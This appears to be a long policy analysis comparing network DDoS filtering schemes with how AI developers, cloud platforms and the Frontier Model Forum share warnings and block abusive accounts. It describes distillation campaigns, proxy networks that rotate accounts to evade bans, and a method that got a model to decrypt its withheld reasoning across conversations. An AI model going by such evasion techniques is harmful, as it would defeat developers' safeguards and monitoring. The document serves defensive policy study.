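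Routers and StopIt servers accept requests only from known machines in their own network or from other StopIt servers, and they can temporarily ignore a sender that makes too many. A router also counts the requests against each of its users. In Liu and colleagues' example, a machine with more than 10 million requests against it in a day counts as misbehaving, and its router may merge the filters against it into broader ones that also block some of its legitimate traffic. The threshold is high because dishonest networks might try to frame an innocent machine. An innocent machine stops answering any network that has made about 1,000 suspicious requests against it, so even 10,000 dishonest networks acting together could not push it over the limit in a day.

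A network that ignores StopIt requests keeps its access to the victim, whereas under AITF it might be cut off. Routers at congested links give each network a share of the capacity, so attack traffic from a network that refuses to filter mostly crowds out other traffic from the same network. This hurts the network's innocent customers, and Liu and colleagues hope that the harm will push the network to deal with the attack traffic.

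On a small test network, StopIt blocked 10 million emulated attackers in less than 30 minutes. In simulations, it protected legitimate connections better than both AITF and pushback. Under pushback, users far from the victim often couldn't complete a file transfer, because each router on a long path divided the capacity again and left them a smaller share. StopIt did less well when the attackers flooded a shared link by sending traffic to a machine that accepted it. The victim shared the link but wasn't the destination, so it couldn't ask for a filter.

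AITF and StopIt required changes to routers at many companies. AITF added a new header to packets, and StopIt needed Passport, new router software and a server in each network. The tools that operators adopted require less change.

| Tool | What a request describes | What happens to the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Blackholing | The destination addresses under attack | The neighbouring network discards all of it |
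| Flowspec | Usually a destination, with optional details such as ports or sources | The neighbouring network limits, discards or redirects it |
| DOTS | The addresses or services under attack | A mitigation service decides how to filter it |

### Blackholing

Blackholing means discarding all traffic to an address. In remotely triggered blackholing, the victim's network requests this from a neighbouring network by announcing the address to it through BGP. The announcement carries a label, called a community, that marks the address for blackholing.

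Each network used to choose its own label. *From an Idea to Reality*, a talk by King (2016), listed different triggers at several exchange points, where many networks connect to one another, and at large providers such as NTT and Hurricane Electric. A customer with several providers had to know the right trigger for each. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) therefore defined a common label, BLACKHOLE, whose numerical value ends in 666, the number many operators already used.

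If a web hosting company's server at 192.0.2.10 is under attack, the company can send its provider a route for that single address with the BLACKHOLE label. The provider should accept the route only if the company is entitled to announce the surrounding address block and the provider has agreed to honour the label on that connection. The provider then discards all traffic addressed to 192.0.2.10 and adds another label that keeps the route from spreading to other networks. Normal delivery resumes when the company withdraws the route.

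King and colleagues make the request advisory, as it was in the pushback draft, so each operator can ignore it. Routers should not act on the label unless their operator has configured them to. Two directly connected networks have to agree on its use beforehand.

Blackholing discards the poor traffic along with the attack, so visitors who reach the attacked server through that provider lose it completely. It helps the good traffic, because the web host's other customers get their share of the connection back. The blackhole should therefore cover as few addresses as possible, ideally just one.

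An attacker could use a forged request to take the victim offline without a flood. BGP has no built-in way to detect that a network along the route has added the label to someone else's announcement. King and colleagues recommend strict filters that reject announcements from networks with no right to the addresses, so that a neighbour can cut off only addresses it is entitled to announce.

### How often blackholing works

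In *Inferring BGP Blackholing Activity in the Internet* (2017), Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues searched public and private BGP data for blackhole requests. They found that hundreds of networks and about 50 exchange points offered blackholing. Between 2014 and 2017, the number of blackholed prefixes grew sixfold, peaking at about 5,000 at once, requested by up to 400 autonomous systems. Their traffic measurements showed that blackholing was very effective at discarding packets, including legitimate ones, before they reached the target.

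Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues (2019), in *Down the Black Hole*, compared blackhole requests with the traffic that crossed one large European exchange point over 104 days. On average, blackholing removed only about half of the traffic to the blackholed addresses.

How exchange points work helps explain the low figure. A member usually sends one request to a route server, a machine that passes BGP messages to the other members, and each decides whether to act on it. Traffic from members that don't act still reaches the victim. Some may ignore the request by accident. King and colleagues note that networks usually reject routes for blocks smaller than 256 addresses, and a careful blackhole request covers a single address. An operator has to make an exception to its normal rules to honour one.

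Nawrocki and colleagues also found signs of a flooding attack in only about a third of some 34,000 blackholing events. More than 2,000 events concerned the addresses of home DSL users, although networks usually request a blackhole because of an attack on a server. Networks therefore carried out many requests for which the exchange itself could not have confirmed an attack. Those requests may still have been justified, since a flood could have reached the victim by a route that avoided the exchange. A recipient risks little by acting on an unconfirmed request, because the requester is asking to lose its own traffic.

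### Flowspec and its validation rule

BGP Flow Specification, or Flowspec, lets a network describe unwanted traffic more precisely. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules*, by Loibl, Hares and colleagues, sets out the current version of the standard, which was first published in 2009. A rule can combine properties such as source and destination addresses, ports, protocol and packet length, and it applies only to packets that match all of them. One example in the paper matches packets that use port 25, the port for email, and are going to any of the 256 addresses in 192.0.2.0/24. The victim of a flood on that port could block this traffic and keep its website reachable.

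Each rule can carry an action. The action closest to pushback limits matching traffic to a maximum rate in bytes per second, and a rate of zero discards all of it. Other actions limit the number of packets, redirect the traffic or mark it for different treatment.

A network that accepts such rules from outside needs to know that the sender isn't blocking someone else's traffic. By default, a router accepts a rule only if it meets three conditions:

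- The rule names a destination prefix.
- The rule comes from the same source as the router's best route to that destination.
- No other neighbouring network has announced a route to a smaller block inside that destination.

Suppose provider A has a neighbour, B, that has announced the only route to 192.0.2.0/24. B sends A a rule to discard traffic to 192.0.2.10 on port 53. The rule is valid because A already sends all traffic for that address to B. If another neighbour, C, sends A the same rule, A rejects it because A's best route to the address doesn't lead to C.

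Suppose that C has announced a route to 192.0.2.128/25, the upper half of the block. If B asks A to filter all of 192.0.2.0/24, the rule fails the third condition because it would also stop traffic that A delivers to C. B can instead ask A to filter only the lower half, 192.0.2.0/25. Pushback used the same kind of routing information to narrow an overbroad signature, but the upstream router did the narrowing, not the requester.

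Loibl and colleagues explain that A can safely comply with a valid request because B could discard the packets on arrival anyway. Dropping them earlier takes nothing from anyone else and saves A from carrying them. A doesn't have to establish whether an attack is under way or whether B has judged it correctly. It only has to check that B is entitled to make the request, which it can do with records it already keeps. An AI provider has no public routing table that shows who is entitled to complain about an account.

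The Flowspec check depends on accurate routes. A network that falsely announces someone else's addresses could attract their traffic and then pass the check, though by then it could discard the traffic itself. Routers have to repeat the check whenever routes change, because a network may lose its route to an address it was entitled to filter. An operator can switch off the requirement to name a destination, but the other two conditions then no longer apply, and unwanted filtering rules can get through.

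The original procedure also caused a problem at exchange points. It required the neighbour that sent a rule to appear first in the rule's list of networks, but a route server leaves its own network out of that list, so members couldn't exchange Flowspec rules through one. *Revised Validation Procedure for BGP Flow Specifications*, by Uttaro, Alcaide and colleagues, changed the test in 2021. A router now compares the first network listed in the rule with the first in its best route. This lets rules pass through a route server, but a dishonest member could make a false rule look valid by putting another network's number first. The recipient can't prevent this, but the route server can if it knows its members and checks what they send.

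Uttaro and colleagues also made it easier for an operator to send rules from one central controller to all the routers in its own network. That change removes an obstacle for security teams that want to filter an attack at their own borders, but it doesn't help with requests between companies.

Routers can hold only a limited number of rules, and a faulty detection program can send too many, even if each rule is valid. Loibl and colleagues advise providers to consider limiting the number they accept. They also advise letting outsiders use only selected actions, because redirection in particular could give a neighbour access to parts of the network it should not reach.

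### DOTS and paid mitigation

With blackholing and Flowspec, the victim must specify which traffic to drop. A company without its own security team may not know, and may prefer to hire a mitigation service, which diverts the company's incoming traffic to its own equipment, removes what looks like an attack and forwards the rest. DDoS Open Threat Signaling, or DOTS, is a standard way to request help from such a service.

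*DDoS Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) Architecture* (Mortensen, Reddy.K and colleagues) assumes that the two sides have agreed on terms before any attack. The customer runs a program called a DOTS client, and the provider runs a DOTS server. They authenticate each other and keep a connection open with regular short messages, since a new one might be hard to establish during a flood. *Distributed Denial-of-Service Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) Signal Channel Specification* (Boucadair, Shallow and Reddy.K) defines the protocol for this connection.

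When an attack begins, the client sends a request that lists the addresses or services that need protection and can include measurements of the attack. The server has to reject the request if those addresses or services don't belong to the customer. If the provider also supplies the customer's internet connection, it may have assigned the addresses itself and can check its own records. An independent mitigation company has no such records, but it can test beforehand whether the customer controls the addresses, and the contract can set penalties for false claims.

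The server may also refuse for other reasons, within the limits of the contract, but it has to give a reason. If it accepts, it reports to the customer on what it is protecting and on its progress, and the customer reports whether the filtering is helping. Pushback's STATUS messages gave the congested router only traffic measurements, whereas a DOTS requester also learns whether the other side has agreed to act. Protection ends when the customer cancels it or the agreed time runs out.

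If a company asks two unconnected mitigation services for help at the same time, each may try to divert the same traffic to itself. Mortensen and colleagues warn that in one of the worst cases the traffic could circulate permanently and never reach the company. They suggest asking one service at a time or giving each a different set of addresses to protect.

DOTS allows requests to travel further, as pushback did. A mitigation service that can't cope with an attack may ask a second service for help and include the second service's results in its reports to the customer. A contract between the customer and both services typically covers privacy and authorizes the first service to make requests on the customer's behalf.

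### Why pushback did not spread between companies

Pushback's automatic detection was one of its weak points. Xu and Guérin (2005), in *On the Robustness of Router-based Denial-of-Service (DoS) Defense Systems*, tested the local control that must detect an attack before pushback can begin. They found that even a single attacker could vary its flooding so that losses stayed below the 10% threshold while ordinary connections still suffered badly. They did not test the requests to upstream routers, but a router sends those only after it detects an attack. Xu and Guérin also observed that defences inside routers had not been widely deployed, and linked this to doubts about how they would cope with more sophisticated attacks.

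Another obstacle was that those who paid for filtering were not those who benefited, a split Mirković and colleagues had noted. When network operators discussed a new mitigation service from AT&T in 2004, one wrote that internet providers did so little filtering because it "only benefits the other guy". Sheldon (2004), in *Real-Time Mitigation of Denial of Service Attacks Now Available With AT&T*, agreed and summed up the position as "No dime, no do."

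The later tools avoid both problems by relying on an existing business relationship. The victim's network or its mitigation service decides when to act, so an attacker can't avoid filtering by staying below a fixed threshold in someone else's router. With blackholing and DOTS, the two sides agree in advance that one will act on the other's requests. Loibl and colleagues consider it a substantial advantage that Flowspec runs over existing BGP connections, because operators can add it to equipment and relationships they already have. The customer can pay for the filtering directly or as part of its internet service.

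All three tools also normally let requesters ask for filtering only for addresses they control or deliver traffic to. This restriction covers much of what pushback's designers had left to future security rules. A provider that filters traffic to a customer's own addresses at that customer's request has little reason to fear a complaint from anyone else.

Filtering usually happens closer to the victim than pushback's designers wanted. A blackhole normally takes effect only in the neighbouring network, and a mitigation service has to receive the flood before it can remove the attack traffic. The network where the attack starts may have no contract with the victim and play no part in stopping the attack, so the machines behind it stay connected and can be used against another target.

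## Threat sharing among AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum

Blackholing and DOTS depend on terms that two organisations agree before an attack begins. Six large AI companies also have a standing agreement, made through the Frontier Model Forum, but it commits them to share information, not to filter anything. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in 2023, and the other two members are Amazon and Meta. These companies compete for customers and run their models separately, so they mostly exchange warnings as peers.

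### What the members agreed to share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes the terms more fully. Sharing is voluntary, and the information has to fall into one of three categories.

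| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, to hack, or to act on its own |

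A recipient may use the information for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. It may improve its threat detection, misuse monitoring, safeguards or incident response plans. It may also use the information in model development, model evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies and checks of its own systems for weaknesses. For example, a company can train its model to resist a jailbreak it learned about from a rival, but it can't use the rival's information to build a better product.

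The Forum describes the first year's results only in general terms. It credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and with helping to produce resources against misuse. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, adds that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. These examples mostly concern flaws in models, which any developer can fix without knowing who exploited them. The Forum gives no count of warnings about particular attackers or of cases in which a warning led a member to act.

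It is also unclear from the Forum's brief whether members may share account details. An email address or a payment card might count as information about a possible attacker, and the permitted uses include building profiles of attackers. But the Forum does not mention account identifiers in the brief, and it defines threats narrowly, as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". Someone who breaks into a developer's systems to steal a model clearly fits this definition. A fraudster who pays for an account and asks for polite letters to send to pensioners may not, because the target is the pensioners and the model is working as intended.

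The Forum also describes no duty to act on a warning, no deadline for checking it and no procedure for replying. This fits the brief's distinction between sharing information and responding to an incident. Sharing is continuous and meant to prevent future harm. In a response, the affected developer leads the effort to contain an incident that has already begun, often in a hurry. The Forum lists outsiders who may help, including lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but it does not list other AI developers. Pushback is a form of response under this distinction, because a congested router sends neighbouring routers requests to help contain an attack in progress.

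### How Anthropic recognised the distillation campaigns

The members' warnings about abusive accounts are easiest to understand in the case of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) calls the more advanced model the teacher and the less advanced one the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that collect a competitor's outputs without permission. The competitor loses part of its lead, and the student model can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

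Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of such attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence cited for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers | Details attached to requests, which led to particular researchers |
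| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Details attached to requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools by agents | Request details, the infrastructure used, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic could tell little from a single prompt. One type asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give conclusions backed by complete reasoning, which an ordinary customer might well want. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts also sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods.

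Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. These services spread requests across many accounts with Anthropic and cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

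Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". An indicator is a trace, such as a network address, that lets others recognise the same actor. Anthropic did not name the recipients, list the indicators or say whether another company had closed any accounts as a result. Industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms also helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the campaigns.

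The company making the accusation has a commercial interest in the matter, and it also used the article to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips. Its detailed evidence remains in its own logs. US agencies later made the same accusation against all three developers.

### From detection to countermeasures

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House issued a memorandum later that month on what it called industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mostly in China. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the administration promised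 to tell AI companies about such attempts and help them coordinate.

By the summer the companies had apparently not gone beyond detecting distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, executive director of the Forum, which runs the exchange, as saying that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation" about how to counter it, because of worries about competition law. The article's writers helped draft a bill to ease those worries, so they had reason to stress the obstacle, but the quotation is Meserole's. He also told a congressional subcommittee in June that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

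A warning may have little time to be useful, as a campaign against OpenAI that July shows. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI traced the first activity to the beginning of the month. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

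The operators wanted the protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the model's internal record of working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users, but the operators could still access encrypted reasoning data. They copied it from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its controls on new ones, expanded its monitoring and fixed the flaw that had let the encrypted data work across conversations. It attributed a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot AI, without publishing technical evidence.

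OpenAI also shared information about the incident with the Forum and similar groups, and said that other companies' models had the same flaw. A description of the flaw would let every member protect its own model, while a list of the 15,000 users would help only members whose services those people had also used. Johnson does not report which of these OpenAI shared, when it shared them, or whether another developer closed any accounts in response.

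In September 2026 three US agencies published advice on the problem. In this joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers that Anthropic had named. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) The agencies describe operations deliberately spread over several AI developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries, with software that switches to another route when one is blocked. They recommend three measures:

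- detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and networks;
- subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, so that the outputs are worth less as training material;
- comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries, to find campaigns that no single company would recognise.

Altered responses are closer to pushback's rate limit than to a ban, since the suspect keeps some service. They may also delay the operators' switch to another route, because the operators do not immediately know they have been detected. If the developer wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers with no explanation.

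The government has also threatened penalties. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that covert distillation by Chinese firms could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. American companies need a licence to supply a firm on that list. These penalties would target the company behind a campaign, whereas a developer can ban only the accounts it has found. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* still described the company's defence as a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

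### Warnings about other misuse

Distillation gives developers an unusually strong reason to cooperate. US officials estimate that American AI companies lose billions of dollars in revenue a year to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A developer that receives a warning about distillation is a likely victim too, so it has its own reasons to investigate. The main victims of a scam or phishing campaign are outside the industry, so a developer that acted on a warning about one would be spending money to protect others, much as a source network does when it filters a flood aimed at someone else.

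Developers share information about such cases, though usually after dealing with the accounts on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI phishing and scripting support* describes how the company disabled the accounts of a group that used its model for phishing emails and routine code, then gave indicators to unnamed industry partners.

A public report can also warn other developers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to an actor whose work OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. It thanked Anthropic for publishing enough detail to make the connection. The actor may have moved to Claude after OpenAI intervened, or may have used both models all along. Either way, OpenAI's action did not end the operation, and OpenAI learned of the link only when Anthropic published its findings.

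Toner argued that efforts against distillation should favour measures that also help against other threats, and gave sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse as examples. A developer that compares payment methods or network addresses with its rivals could use the same tools to find a fraud ring, but it would still have to decide whether a fraud ring falls within the Forum's definition of a threat.

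### How far the exchange resembles pushback

If OpenAI warns Google about a group of distillers, Google might close their accounts on its own service, keep watching them or decide that the warning is mistaken. None of these choices would reduce the distillers' traffic to OpenAI, which benefits mainly from the chance that Google will share warnings in return.

Anthropic's decision to notify cloud providers is closer to the original design. Some of the distillation requests reached Claude through cloud platforms, which are upstream of Anthropic on the prompt path and could restrict the customers who sent those requests. Anthropic says it shared indicators with these providers, but it does not say it asked them to limit anyone's use or to pass a request on to the resellers behind the accounts.

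A signature is also harder to transfer between developers than between routers. Every router can compare a destination prefix with the packets it forwards, and the prefix means the same thing everywhere. An account name from Anthropic's records doesn't identify an account at OpenAI. A payment card, network address or repeated prompt may match OpenAI's records, but only if the operators used it there too. Just Security reports that CNAS has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Because even a small change in wording normally produces a different code, ordinary hashes would miss the prompt variations that Anthropic described.

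The July campaign would have been hard for a pushback router to target too. The 4,000 users sent an average of four matching prompts each over the two days, so a cap on each user's traffic would hardly have affected them. Mahajan and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with floods in which every machine sends less traffic than an average innocent user. OpenAI could still group the users by the pattern in their prompts, information that a router does not have.

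A developer that sends a warning is not known to receive anything like pushback's STATUS report in return. It can see from its own logs whether new accounts are replacing the ones it banned, but not what a recipient did. Anthropic did receive confirmation from industry partners, but this helped it identify the operators and did not describe the effect of any restrictions.

Blocking at one company may also move the activity to another. Dropping attack packets at an upstream router removes them and frees space on the congested link, but a distiller blocked by one developer can send the same prompts to a competitor. Just Security makes a related point about plans to release powerful models only to trusted customers at first, arguing that if several companies have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough. A warning system therefore works best if it includes every developer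 whose model would do as a substitute. No start-up is a member of the Forum, and neither is SpaceXAI, whose Grok model the three US agencies list as a target. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with other leading AI companies.

The Decoder compares the arrangement to the cybersecurity industry, where companies routinely exchange data about attacks. The exchange within the Forum resembles this more than it resembles pushback. Like a Forum member, a bank that learns of a phishing site from another bank receives a description, checks it against its own records and decides for itself what to do.

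### The US government's hubs

The US government has also been planning threat exchanges, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Companies in one sector, such as banking or water supply, use an ISAC to tell one another about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of summer 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. It would probably help AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to new phishing methods, autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

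In February 2026 the centre was still a proposal. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that a draft memorandum was passing through the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he also said the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. Meserole made a similar case to Congress in June, urging policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He runs one of those channels, but his argument that companies share more readily with people they already trust does not depend on his role.

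A separate coordination group followed in July 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a link between AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals, banks and energy companies. Advanced models can find many software weaknesses, and the group lets members share those findings and avoid duplicating work. It includes developers of open-source models, though Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, did not name them.

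| Exchange | Who takes part | What they share | Would it carry a warning about an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Flaws in models, threats and dangerous capabilities | Possibly, as information about a threat |
| Proposed AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | AI security threats | Undecided in February 2026 |
| Coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Weaknesses that AI finds in software | Not part of its stated purpose |

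Reports of software flaws and reports of abusive accounts need different handling. A report of a flaw goes to whoever maintains the program, who can repair it for every user without identifying an attacker or cutting off a customer. A report about an abusive account is useful only to a company that serves the same person, and it loses value as soon as that person opens a new account. If the report is wrong, an innocent customer may lose access. A hospital in the coordination group could therefore learn of a weakness in its software and repair it, yet have no way to ask an AI developer to stop an agent that is attacking it.

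In October, Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*) reported that CISA, which had been helping to plan the AI-ISAC, was not part of a newer White House task force on AI security. In November, Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) cited experts who thought the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

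## Abuse flags where models are sold through clouds and resellers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another, but they don't send one another prompts. When a reseller buys access to a developer's model through a cloud platform, prompts pass between the companies much as packets pass along a chain of routers. Each company could ask its neighbour in the chain to block some prompts.

The comparison with routers has a limit, though, because a flood always reaches its victim, who therefore knows about it. A cloud platform usually runs the developer's model on its own machines, so it can answer a prompt without the developer knowing that anyone sent it.

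### Who watches the prompts

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. It hosts the models itself and states that customers' prompts and the models' replies are not available to OpenAI. To detect abuse, Microsoft uses classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, to check prompts and replies for harmful material. Other software scores each customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, as do signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft's employees can take over when the automated result is too uncertain.

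If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the abuse continues, or immediately if it is severe. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to opt out of having their prompts stored for review or read by Microsoft staff. Microsoft warns that this may make its detection less accurate.

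Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for the same period, and AWS staff may read traffic that classifiers flag. AWS does not share any of this material with the developers. It emails customers about suspected violations and may suspend those who break the rules or don't reply.

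Google Cloud has separate rules for what it calls "Advanced AI", a category that includes the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It normally keeps logs of every prompt and reply for up to 30 days, and both Google and the models' developers run automated tools on the logs to look for abuse. Google's employees may then contact the customer, and Google may suspend the account. To use Claude Fable 5, a customer must also agree to share this data with Anthropic.

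| | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI models on Azure | "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scans for abuse | AWS | Microsoft | Google and the developer |
| What the platform stores | All traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models | Flagged material for human review | All prompts and replies |
| Can the developer examine it? | No | No | Yes, with automated tools |
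| Who contacts the customer | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
| Who can suspend access | AWS | Microsoft | Google |

On Bedrock and Azure, the company that detects the abuse also controls the account, so it can act without asking anyone. But each platform works from its own records, so someone Microsoft suspends for misusing an OpenAI model can open an AWS account and use an OpenAI model there. OpenAI is the one company with an interest in both accounts, but it can't read the prompts from either.

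Google's arrangement leaves more room for a pushback-style request. Anthropic's software may detect a pattern in the logs, but Google contacts the customer and suspends the account. Google Cloud does not explain how a model developer's finding reaches its staff, or whether they have to act on it. The customer's use of Claude also falls under Anthropic's commercial terms, so Anthropic may have an agreement with someone whose account only Google can close.

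These arrangements changed several times during 2026. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* ruled out prompt storage and human review, though AWS might share anonymised classifier results with developers. When Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reached Bedrock in June, AWS required customers to let it share their data with the developer before they could use either model. AWS has since dropped that requirement for Fable 5. In August, Google Cloud named only Google as running the investigative tools, but by November it also named the developers.

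### A request to withdraw a model

Within days of the June launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS announced this on June 12 and that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected.

In this documented case, Anthropic asked AWS to restrict use of its models for reasons unrelated to catching a misuser. The signature was the model's name, so it matched every customer. Such a request is easy to carry out because AWS doesn't have to look at anyone's prompts or decide who is suspicious. To describe a particular abusive customer to AWS as easily, Anthropic would have needed some record of that customer's activity.

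In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that it needs to keep records of exchanges because sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it would miss the connection between those tasks. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to having their prompts retained.

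Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send flags straight to the customer without review by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026.

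It makes sense to send an abuse flag to the customer if an employee or a thief is misusing its account. A bank can find out which of its staff or programs sent a prompt far more easily than Anthropic can, and it has good reason to stop a thief. If the customer itself is responsible, the flag only warns it that someone has noticed, so it matters a great deal which customers are eligible. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 companies, many of them banks and other regulated businesses with their own compliance staff.

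### A code for each user

Most applications send all their users' prompts through one account. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that they attach a safety identifier to each request, which is a code that stands for the user who made it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise the user without learning who they are. If the user hasn't logged in, the application can send a code for the session instead.

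Suppose an application has 50,000 users, who together send 500,000 requests a day. One user is trying to get help with a biological weapon and sends 40 of those requests. OpenAI's classifiers flag many of the 40.

Without safety identifiers, OpenAI can refuse flagged requests one by one, but the only account it can restrict is the application's. OpenAI says it returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. In the example, 49,999 innocent people would lose the service along with the abuser.

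A rate limit like pushback's would be no better. If OpenAI accepted only half of the application's requests, chosen at random, it would reject 250,000 a day. About 20 of those would come from the abuser, who could send them again.

With safety identifiers, OpenAI can see that the flagged requests all carry the same code. It can first delay that user's replies while it runs extra checks, without other users noticing. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it can block all requests that carry the code.

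| What OpenAI blocks | Innocent users who lose access |
|---|---|
| The account of a reseller that serves the application | 49,999, plus everyone using the reseller's other applications |
| The application's account | 49,999 |
| The abuser's safety identifier | None, if the flag is right and the code belongs to one person |

OpenAI also tells the application what it has done. Its reference page for programmers, *Safety*, gives the format of the notice. Each notice contains an identifier, a label marking it as a warning or a deactivation, and a reason field, which may be blank. Pushback requests have no field for a reason.

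For now, the scheme covers only part of the misuse that worries AI developers. OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that its criteria may change. OpenAI does not mention fraud or phishing.

### What the code leaves to trust

In Pushback, routers used their own routing tables to narrow a broad signature. With safety identifiers, the application supplies the detail in advance by labelling every request, so OpenAI can filter requests itself without waiting for the application to cooperate. This is closer to AITF, in which packets carried a record of their route.

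AITF had a way to detect a forged label. OpenAI can check that a request comes from the application, because it carries the application's API key, but not that the code belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. It has to rely on the application to

- give each person one code and keep using it;
- avoid putting one user's prompts under another user's code;
- stop a blocked user from coming back with a new account.

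A careless application can defeat the scheme by generating a new code for every session, because the abuser in the example then only has to log in again. A dishonest application could spread its own misuse over thousands of invented users, none of whom would stand out. OpenAI tries to deter both by warning that an organisation with repeated violations may lose all access, so an application that can't control its users eventually puts the other 49,999 at risk too. AITF dealt with uncooperative networks in a similar way, by letting the victim cut off everyone behind them.

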